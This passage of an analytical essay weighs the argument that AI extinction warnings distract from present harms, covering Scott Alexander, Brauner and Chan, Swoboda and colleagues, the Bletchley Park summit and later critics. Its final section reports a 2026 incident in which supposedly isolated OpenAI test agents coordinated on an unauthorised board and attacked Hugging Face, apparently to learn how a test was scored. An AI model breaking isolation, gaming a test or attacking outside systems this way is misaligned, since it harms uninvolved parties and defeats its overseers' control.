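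The distraction argument therefore holds only if the two topics are close enough to compete for the same attention, but not so close that interest in one increases interest in the other. Alexander used terms from economics, in which two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. He was sarcastic about the idea that near-term and long-term worries about AI might be "the only two substitute goods in the entire intellectual universe".

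All this shows that the argument is unusual, not that it is wrong. People may avoid it out of politeness. Alexander suggests that campaigners have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another's causes, and that it breaks down when a cause looks so silly that abandoning it would do no harm. The argument is also not quite as rare as he thought. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of a new disease that had infected only a few thousand. That is almost exactly his pneumonia example, and the advice proved wrong, but a mistaken forecast about a virus is not evidence about AI.

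Another reader thought competition for attention matters only when a topic already takes up a large share of it. Police shootings might, in this reader's view, but long-term AI risk did not. That was a fair defence in 2021, but a much weaker one by the summer of 2023, when the extinction statement had been front-page news.

Alexander thought the argument might work better for money. A charity with a budget for disability has to choose between looking for cures and supporting disabled people now. But the money for research on long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with threats to humanity's survival, rather than from a general AI budget. Alexander expected that if the fund gave up on AI, it would turn to nuclear war or pandemics, so researchers on algorithmic bias would gain nothing. He was probably right about donors of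 that kind. But a government that sets aside a fixed sum for AI research, or a university department with one post to fill, does face the choice he described in the disability case.

### Shared causes

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan responded to the objection in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August 2023. Brauner was a doctoral researcher at Oxford and Chan a doctoral student at Mila in Montreal. Both had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. The complaint they had heard most often was that the statement distracted from present harms. They called this a "false dichotomy", because present harms and the risk of extinction have some of the same causes.

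One cause is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan describe a system that was supposed to allocate health care by need, but its designers measured need by the cost of a patient's past care. Because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, the system discriminated against them. People who fear a powerful machine with the wrong goal worry about the same kind of mistake, in which a system pursues the measure its designers chose and misses the purpose behind it.

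The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency. It wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments, pushing tens of thousands of families into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead organisations to hand more decisions to increasingly capable systems, until people can no longer take back control.

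They propose four measures. Governments would give the public more say over computing power and data, partly by monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power and for what. Independent auditors would examine the laboratories. People would oversee critical decisions, and nobody would use AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons. Companies would spend less on making systems smarter and more on safety, transparency and social effects, and governments would fund researchers outside industry.

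The health care example is the best part of Brauner and Chan's case. The Dutch example fits less well, because if officials wanted to catch fraud cheaply, a system that did exactly what they wanted could still have ruined families. The measures also overlap only partly. Auditors could find both bias in a tax office's software and dangerous abilities in a new language model, but a government watching for very large uses of computing power would probably never notice the tax office. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

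They also answer a slightly different question from the one the critics raised. Shared causes mean that governments *could* deal with both kinds of harm together, but the critics were complaining that governments and newspapers were not doing so. Price and Connelly, who also argued that present and future risks are connected, did not address this complaint either. The appeal for cooperation has continued, however. Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, asks people worried about AI's other harms to see "AI Doom" as mostly one step beyond what already concerns them.

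### Status, and the likelihood of extinction

One of Alexander's readers wondered whether critics dismissed the long-term risk because "the wrong people" were worrying about it. People who fear extinction later developed this suggestion into a fuller explanation of why the argument comes up so often about AI, in which the two sides are competing for status. On this account, any government that acts against the risk of extinction makes those who dismissed it look foolish and vindicates those who have long warned of it. The public may then trust their views on other subjects too. If the people who gain respect care less about bias or surveillance, work on present harms could suffer even though the public is as interested in those harms as before.

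On this account, Alexander's police example sounds wrong because the same people tend to campaign against both brutality and faked evidence, so success on one issue doesn't raise a rival group's standing.

Competition for status explains the bitterness of the dispute better than a shortage of newspaper columns does. But theories about motives are hard to test, and this one can make the critics seem pettier than they are. Someone convinced that extinction from AI is a fantasy would not want believers in it to advise governments, even if status were not at stake. Another commenter attributed the dispute to concern about credibility rather than rivalry, because superintelligence sounds silly to most people and might give every other warning about AI a bad name.

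Häggström then turns to the underlying disagreement over whether the risk is real. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, he says, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if the risk is real, somebody has to work on it and trying to silence the discussion is a mistake. Critics often link the distraction argument to doubts about the risk themselves. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", then said that putting all the focus on it takes attention from what matters now.

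Häggström's point clears up a good deal, but we cannot tell from the likelihood of extinction whether the warnings reduced attention to biased software. Even a false alarm might make the public curious about AI in general and so help people who study bias, while a justified alarm might crowd them out. The likelihood does determine whether any such loss was worth it. A government that neglected wrongful arrests for a year to prevent a catastrophe might have a defence, but not if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

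There are also many positions between dismissing the risk of extinction and treating it as an emergency. Richards and colleagues wrote in Noema that their proposed checkpoints would show when the hypothetical risk becomes more pressing and "may need to be prioritized". On that view, a warning could be a distraction in 2023 and good advice some years later.

Häggström complains that critics rarely explain what is wrong with the case for existential risk. This is true of Mittelstadt and Wachter, who gave no reasons for their forecast, but not of Richards and colleagues, who gave many. Häggström also suggests that people used to seeing social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may have trouble taking seriously a danger that would kill everyone. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay, and a critic could just as easily invent a psychological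 explanation for fear of extinction.

He is more convincing about a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by much smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later quoted Hinton without the "even though" clause. The omission makes Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination, but a person can rank extinction first and still want both problems dealt with immediately.

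### The argument set out as premises

Opinion pieces seldom state all their assumptions, so Swoboda and colleagues tried to supply the missing ones. *Ethics and Information Technology* published their analysis in November 2025, following a preprint in January. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. He was therefore helping to judge an argument that critics had used against his employer's best-known publication. The paper states his affiliation, and anyone can check its reasoning, but the laws and companies it uses as examples still deserve a close look.

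Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

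The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with real harms that AI causes today. Together, the two premises imply that it does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

As worded, the argument is easier to refute than it should be, because it requires all four effects and disproving any one would defeat it. A critic could reasonably think that one is enough. The list also omits the simplest way the warnings might distract, which is by taking up legislators' and academics' limited time, as Richards and colleagues had described. Swoboda and colleagues say they want a clear and plausible version of the argument and are less concerned with what any particular critic meant, so refuting their version doesn't necessarily refute a given critic's.

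For each effect, they consider whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow, rising almost eightfold from 2022 to 25.2 billion dollars. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that rapid development then caused the fear. They add that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. Their explanation is simpler, but it doesn't refute the critics' claim, which remains unproved. ChatGPT could have attracted most of the investors while the warnings persuaded a few more that the technology was too powerful to miss out on.

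They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but attribute this to the power and money executives already had. They also point out that many signatories of the extinction statement did not share the executives' interests, but we can't tell from the signatures who got meetings with ministers. Their comparison with tobacco and energy companies, which usually played down the risks of their products, may help the critics. If companies normally minimise danger, it is reasonable to look for a special reason when several of them advertise it, although they could simply believe the danger is real.

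The reference to self-regulation is also too narrow, because critics such as Lazar and colleagues worried more about rules that favoured the companies than about having no rules. Swoboda and colleagues reply that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulation. That may well be true, but the regulation could still favour the companies.

The evidence about how companies frame the discussion is thin on both sides. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies care about immediate harms, at least when their brands suffer. They also cite whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. They suggest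 that a company trying to keep staff quiet about every kind of harm was not using existential risk as a distraction. But a company can silence its employees while its chief executive talks to legislators about the distant future, and an apology for an embarrassing product is weak evidence of what the company tells those legislators.

They note that such a strategy would be risky for a company, because frightened voters might demand stricter rules immediately. They also concede that framing could distract people somewhat if it were abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly played down current harms.

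Their best evidence comes from policy. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one that dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models. These examples refute any claim that leaders in these two important governments had neglected present harms in favor of future ones. But the leaders might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

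The veto is also an awkward example. The bill reached Newsom's desk only because legislators had spent time on it. One of his objections was close to what the critics had been saying. He said the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous.

### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They think people who consider existential risk will naturally consider many other ways AI could go wrong. They rely partly on Erich Grunewald's review of public data, which they call "suggestive". They accept that the warnings might cause some distraction, but not a significant amount. For example, someone concerned with present harms might want companies to remove prejudice and abuse from their training data, while someone concerned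 with extinction might think this ineffective against that risk. A laboratory with only one team available would have to choose between this work and work on preventing extinction.

They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". That is sensible given the evidence they discuss, and narrower than saying the argument is false. They show that some governments and companies continued to deal with present harms. But they mostly find that nobody has produced good evidence on whether the warnings increased investment, gave executives more influence or left present harms with less attention than they would otherwise have had.

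The critics made the claim that extinction warnings were a distraction, so they needed to support it with evidence, especially when some of them were asking other people to stop talking. But a lack of evidence for distraction does not show that the warnings helped. Anyone who says that interest in one kind of risk spreads to the other also needs evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues also discuss a related argument based on human frailty, that AI can endanger humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. In this view, we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. If this were correct, it would strengthen the distraction argument, because work on present problems would also protect the future.

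They reply that nobody has shown why people should not do both, and that understanding which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. They say anyone who thinks doing both would take too many resources has to demonstrate it. This is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants extinction research to stop. It is less fair to make of a funder with one grant to give, because then the supporters of each project have to show why theirs deserves the grant.

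### What could be diverted

Much of the disagreement comes from using "attention" to mean several things that behave differently. Public concern can grow most easily. A person can begin the year worried about neither biased software nor extinction and end it worried about both, and Alexander's point about the police suggests how one worry might encourage the other. People will write letters or vote about only so many causes, but warnings about extinction could also take time from a cause unconnected with AI.

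News space is more limited. A newspaper can print more of both kinds of AI story by printing less about other subjects, but a technology reporter who spends a week on the extinction statement cannot spend that week investigating a benefits agency.

Lawmakers' time comes closest to being fixed. One of Alexander's readers called debating time in Congress the clearest case of a zero-sum contest, since time spent on one bill can't be spent on another. But the bill that loses its place may have nothing to do with AI, and a single AI bill can cover several kinds of harm. Whether different AI concerns compete for money depends on the funder. A donor committed to preventing extinction probably wouldn't fund research on bias anyway, while an agency with a fixed AI budget has to divide it.

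Even good data might not end the argument. Suppose a newspaper published 100 stories about AI each month before the extinction warnings and 200 afterwards, while stories about present harms rose from 40 to 60 a month. The number of stories about present harms would have grown by half, but their share of AI coverage would have fallen from 40 to 30 per cent.

Someone defending the warnings can say that present harms got 20 more stories a month, so the warnings took nothing from them. A critic can reply that present harms lost a quarter of their share, and would have had 80 of the 200 stories if the newspaper had kept to its old proportions. Both are right about the figures, but they disagree about what would have happened without the warnings. The table shows three possibilities, again using invented numbers, and assumes that present harms would otherwise have kept their 40 per cent share.

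| AI stories a month without the warnings | Stories on present harms without the warnings | Stories on present harms that actually appeared | Effect of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 more |
| 150 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 200 | 80 | 60 | 20 fewer |

If ChatGPT alone would have doubled the newspaper's coverage of AI, the warnings reduced its coverage of present harms by 20 stories a month. If AI coverage would otherwise have stayed where it was, the warnings added 20 stories a month on present harms. We cannot determine which is true from the newspaper's archive, because it contains only the stories that appeared.

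Whether the number or the share of stories matters more depends on their purpose. Twenty extra investigations might uncover a faulty welfare system, however many articles about superintelligence appeared alongside them. The share may matter more to a minister who reads only a few of the stories to get a quick impression of what people fear from AI.

### Who decides what the problem is

The critics have a better argument, about who sets the agenda, which does not depend on attention being zero-sum. Suppose a government doubles its meetings about AI, and present harms get more time than before. If the companies that build the largest models decide what the meetings are about, much of the discussion will concern how to control future versions of those models. Families whom a tax office had wrongly accused of fraud would raise other questions, perhaps whether the office should have automated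 the decision at all and who would compensate them. They might get a sympathetic hearing and still find that the proposed law did not apply to the software that had harmed them.

The vetoed California bill shows how this could happen. A law that covers only the largest models leaves out a small, specialised program, however much press coverage that program gets.

The way people describe a danger also affects whom they hold responsible for it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and describe concern about existential risk as centred on AI as a potentially autonomous agent that seeks power and seizes control of critical infrastructure. Anyone who starts from that picture will want to know how to restrain the machine, and can more easily put off asking who owns it, who profits from it and who chose to use it on welfare claimants.

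In a 2024 blog post, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that technology companies use existential risk to present themselves as concerned with safety, which relieves the pressure on them to repair the harm they are already causing. He also argued that political leaders use it to cover their own failures. A company could benefit from this reputation even if the public was paying it more attention than ever, as long as people judged it mainly by its plans for machines it had not yet built.

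Swoboda and colleagues' reply, that executives were powerful before anyone listened to warnings about extinction, does not fully answer this. Executives may be invited to a discussion because they are powerful, but the topic affects whose expertise is useful there. Few people outside the leading laboratories have trained a frontier model, so a discussion about controlling the next one favours those who have. Many more people could speak from experience about losing a job or a benefit because of a computer's decision.

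The argument does not apply to everyone who warned of extinction. Hinton and Bengio were prominent in the discussion and had no product to protect. Brauner and Chan, who had collected signatures for the extinction statement, complained that people affected by automated welfare systems had little say in them. People who fear extinction do not have to let companies set the agenda, and some of them oppose it.

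Researchers could also test this version more directly than a claim about public attention. They could compare who testified at hearings before and after May 2023, and check who sat on the advisory bodies governments set up and which AI systems the resulting bills covered.

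## The argument from the November 2023 summit to 2026

When the British government called the first global AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, critics who suspected that extinction warnings were distorting policy had a specific agenda and guest list to object to. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit in June, when, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" and hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed the extinction statement. The timing suggests that the statement influenced the summit, though ChatGPT alone might have persuaded Sunak to hold one.

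### Who paid for the advice

Politico had claimed in September that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, looked into the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak had set up within the government's science and technology department and which was driving the summit's agenda. The group called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" involving large technology companies and the government, and said it included several effective altruists.

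Byline Times (2023) detailed the connections of one member, Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was also advising the foundation and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's research centre, one of the government's partners for the summit. The department did not respond when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

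Connections like these are a good reason to demand disclosure, but they don't show what advice Christiano gave. The Citizens' two accusations also suggest different preferences about regulation. Someone loyal to a large AI company would presumably want rules the company could accept, while someone who thinks its products might kill everyone would want strict rules or a ban. To judge the summit's agenda, we would need to know which of these loyalties had influenced it.

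In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, written for a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's October report. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was directing an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main lieutenants had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Politico wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network urging Washington to concentrate on long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules".

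The report names offices and a source of money, which is more than most of the distraction op-eds had done, but the diversion critics feared remains unproven. A fellow paid by a foundation is an extra member of staff, so a senator who accepts one does not lose anybody working on privacy. The senator's office may still become less balanced if no foundation sends it an expert on welfare software. For comparison, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly 69 million dollars lobbying the federal government in 2022, the year before the extinction statement.

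Three days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than 330 million dollars on preventing harm from future AI models. She described several new policy groups, most with links to effective altruism. One, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had started in August and said it had already met two dozen lawmakers. Matsakis thought there were good arguments against making superintelligence the main concern of AI policy, and that lawmakers should also listen to people outside "this bubble". Some of the groups wanted limits on developing advanced models. It would be odd for an AI company to fund a push for such limits unless it expected them to hurt its rivals more.

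### Complaints about the guest list

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American union federation. They called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the summit to deal with employers who fire people by algorithm, lenders who profile applicants by postcode, and police forces that rely on discredited predictions of crime.

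That is the distraction argument, but the signatories' main demand was for "an equal seat at the table". They wrote that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited", which implies that the government had invited some groups. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions lacked proper representation. Their complaint would be justified even if every extinction warning were sound, because a government preparing for machines that might take most people's jobs would have good reason to consult the unions.

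Amnesty International UK made a more specific objection on the first day of the summit. Damini Satija, the head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI the previous week as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". She accused him of ignoring research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them. Sunak was warning of catastrophe from future AI while recommending the kind of system that had already ruined families in the Netherlands. Fear of extinction may not have led him to recommend it, since governments want to catch fraud anyway, but the recommendation is a clear example of the neglect the critics had in mind.

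Some of the objections came from within the industry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian large language model company Cohere, considered debates about AI causing human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*, June 2023). Three days before the summit, the *Guardian* published an article on his views under a headline calling doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger AI already posed.

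Swoboda and colleagues observe that Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted all three with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. This makes his conclusion seem easier to reach than it is, because a risk can take decades to develop without being deadly, and a deadly one could arrive soon. Deschamps reports in *Cohere co-founder 'skeptical' of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* that Gomez told a technology conference in Toronto that AI was not bound to exceed human capabilities any time soon.

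Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, took a similar position in 2024, saying that AI's current problems deserved full attention. His position and Gomez's are hard to reconcile with the theory that companies talk about extinction to avoid scrutiny or advertise their products. Both men worked for companies that build language models, yet they preferred to discuss present risks. They had commercial interests too, since talk of extinction may frighten a company's customers or lead to rules it doesn't want.

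### Harris's speech and the executive order

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. Harris (2023) began with threats that "could endanger the very existence of humanity", giving AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons as examples. Both could involve people using AI against other people, and she did not mention a machine escaping human control.

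She then described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether a flood of misinformation was not existential for democracy.

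Harris's questions rely on two meanings of "existential". At the summit it meant a threat to all of humanity, while Harris used it for a threat to whatever someone's life depends on. The man's loss might kill him, and it is no less serious because everyone else survives. But the double meaning doesn't determine how a government should divide its time, and people worried about extinction could reply that extinction would be existential for him too.

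Harris's conclusion that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk" didn't depend on the wordplay. She called present harms "additional threats that also demand our action" and never claimed that concern about biological weapons had led anyone to neglect those harms. She was therefore asking for more attention to present harms without making the distraction argument. The "false choice" she rejected was between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

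President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. RNZ (2023) described it as giving the government more oversight of systems that could endanger national security, the economy, public health or safety. The order also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The measures Harris listed included a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals and a requirement that developers give the government their safety test results. The reporting programme would help current patients, and the test results could reveal dangerous abilities in a new model.

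The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) presented Harris's London announcements as building on the executive order. They included an American AI Safety Institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Harris said the philanthropies were responding to her call. In the week of the summit, at least, foundations were promising new money to address present harms.

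Britain and the United States had heard the same warnings of extinction, but the British government concentrated its summit on the most advanced models, while the American order covered both those models and present harms. Evidently, politicians who heard the warnings did not have to choose the narrower agenda. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because a president can instruct many agencies in one order, whereas the organisers of a two-day meeting have to leave most things out.

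Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by comparing it to climate summits, where governments concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. They think it is natural for an international meeting to address global problems. But misinformation crosses borders as easily as language models do, and companies send data-labelling work to poorer countries, so the British government could have organised a summit about either.

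The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claimed that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Politico had linked to the people warning of AI doom, had heavily shaped Biden's order. If that is true and RAND influenced the whole order, people accused of caring only about extinction helped write rules on bias and fraud. RAND may have influenced only the parts about advanced models, in which case its involvement didn't stop other people from writing the rest.

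### Medical ethicists and other critics in 2024

The argument reached the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in April 2024. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about their article, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues wrote that the trouble with catastrophising about AI is that "it sells too well". They asked, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" and argued that privacy, misinformation and the displacement of creative work look inconsequential beside the annihilation of humanity.

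This explanation could hold even if attention were unlimited. A newspaper could print as many stories about bias as before, and its readers could still care less about each one because they were comparing bias with something much worse. Researchers could test this by showing people warnings of extinction and then asking how much bias worries them.

Nancy Jecker, the lead author and a professor of bioethics, also blamed people's motives. In a University of Washington press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she suggested that media outlets wanted clicks, and that technology leaders knew that raising fears of far-off calamities could draw attention away from AI's present harms. She gave no evidence of what those leaders knew. She was more convincing when she said that most people in the industry need not worry about a racist algorithm denying them parole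 or a sexist one denying them a loan, and so might overlook such harms unintentionally.

The article cited a Stanford analysis which found that technology industry authors had produced 71 per cent more scholarly publications on AI ethics than academics between 2014 and 2022. Jecker saw this as a reason to stop industry leading the ethical debate. The finding also means that companies were influencing a field concerned with present harms, not only the discussion of extinction. Jecker had just warned that technology leaders have a conflict of interest, but as an example of a better approach she praised a new partnership between her university and one in Japan, with investment from Amazon and Nvidia.

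Jecker and colleagues also complained that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists identify high-risk patients. But coverage of those benefits would compete with coverage of present harms as well as extinction, so an editor who acted on this complaint could end up giving even less space to biased software.

In an interview with *El País* the same month, Melanie Mitchell said she thought the risk of extinction was speculative because she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. If she is right, the usual case for existential risk fails, because one of its first premises is that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. But a system could know what people value without sharing those values, just as a skilled con artist understands what his victims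 want.

That March, David Thorstad had published a blog post on the distraction argument. He accused companies and politicians of hiding behind existential risk, and argued that focusing on it could worsen existing problems, for example by increasing international tension through an AI arms race. *Nature*'s editors had made the same complaint the year before.

### Later versions

By November 2025 Thorstad was comparing extinction with different problems. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argued for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism rather than on speculation about the far future. He said he wanted people to "spend more time and more money" on today's most pressing problems.

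This version makes more sense as a claim about money. Scott Alexander had expected a fund for long-term risks to turn to nuclear war or pandemics if it gave up on AI. But as Matsakis noted, effective altruists originally worked on causes such as global poverty and infectious disease, and a donor who moved from those to AI could move back. Someone studying biased hiring software would gain nothing from that, so this version gives little support to the people who made the distraction argument in 2023.

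AlgorithmWatch, which says it takes long-term risks seriously, has explained in more detail why it still sees a conflict. In the PDF of its position paper, dated September, AlgorithmWatch (2025) complains that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. In the online version, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops being possible when people rank risks by expected value, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood.

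By the logic of Pascal's wager, even a 1 per cent chance of a practically infinite loss outweighs any present harm, no matter how much time and money is available. Müller and Spielkamp write that "one framework is designed to override the other". They object that this reasoning leaves no place for human rights, which many moral views forbid violating for the sake of a greater total good.

They are right about anyone who applies the calculation without limits. But the result is still large without future generations, because 1 per cent of the eight billion people alive today is 80 million. Someone who rejects longtermism could still find that alarming, so the remaining disagreement is about whether 1 per cent is a reasonable estimate. Müller and Spielkamp doubt that anyone can know, because such numbers come from asking experts about something unprecedented, not from observing repeated trials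 such as coin tosses. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers that involve many steps. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate and so to deal with existential threats. They say that showing this bias exists would take empirical research. If they are right about the steps, even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to oppose surveillance and discrimination now.

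Their other main objection is that treating superintelligence as inevitable leads people to ask how to control it instead of whether anyone should build it. The objection applies to Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. It hardly applies to people who want to halt the work, since they must think stopping is possible.

The AI Now Institute has kept closer to the original argument. It says that in policy fights, concerns about existential risk "have often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. But it now also describes a broader turn against regulation. It says that within fifteen months, Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Even if AI companies had hoped the warnings would bring them favourable rules,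 at least one later seemed to prefer fewer rules.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna developed their criticism of AI hype into a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, and Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a May 2026 post. They still see the warnings as part of the hype, so they have had less reason than AlgorithmWatch to look for a middle position.

Others have borrowed the complaint about ideology and money but not its conclusion. An opinion piece in Spiked (2023) after the summit said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It took the term TESCREAL from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who use it for seven overlapping beliefs that include longtermism and effective altruism, and blamed billionaires for making those beliefs respectable. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured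 and cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt that traced much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a few donors connected to effective altruism.

Gebru and her co-authors had used the same connections to argue for holding companies to account, while Sacks used them to discredit people calling for strict regulation. But people who lose work or benefits because of an algorithm can come to distrust AI without being influenced by donors. By April 2026, campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were calling safety advocates "doomers" and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, accusing them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

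### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2023 critics could contrast the harms AI had already caused with a loss of control, which had not happened. The *Washington Post* report on elite students, which Price quotes, called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The contrast became harder to draw after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

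METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

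The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm to a real company. It was also a loss of control, because the AI agents attacked a target outside the test. It is therefore no longer accurate to call loss of control science fiction without specifying which kind. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had drawn a more useful distinction in 2023, between ordinary security failures and losing control of civilisation. The attack was a security failure, but the attacker was a group of AI agents, not a person misusing one.

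The attack is not evidence that AI will cause extinction. The agents broke into a company's computers, but they still depended on people for electricity and chips, as Blake Richards and his co-authors had predicted in *Noema*. The writers also assumed, though, that people would see a danger growing and intervene. OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. That is a reason to be less confident that people will notice in time, but a week's delay over a break-in does not mean that nobody would notice a machine taking over power stations.

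The attack gives some support to the reasoning behind the extinction warnings. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were only trying to understand a test, and they attacked a company that had no part in setting their goals because doing so seemed useful. This is a small-scale example of the behavior the warnings predicted, in which machines seek resources and access regardless of their goals. A similar action by a far more capable system might be much more dangerous, but one incident is not enough to estimate how likely that is.

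Critics of the warnings can also find support in the incident. A company built the agents, chose to test them and failed to isolate them, so DAIR's demand that companies take responsibility for what their products do applies directly. It applies whether or not the agents understood anything. A program that strings words together without grasping their meaning can still write a command that breaks into a computer, and Hugging Face would need the same protection from it.

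That year's warnings were about the speed of AI development. They included a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

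Ryan Calo predicted in 2023 that companies would respond to the risk of extinction with white papers and workshops. Admitting outside evaluators is a bigger commitment than that, if they can publish what they find. But the civil society groups' complaint about Bletchley Park would still apply. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI might catch the next group of agents before it attacks anyone, but they would not be able to examine the software a benefits office uses to accuse people of fraud.

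## What studies found about distraction

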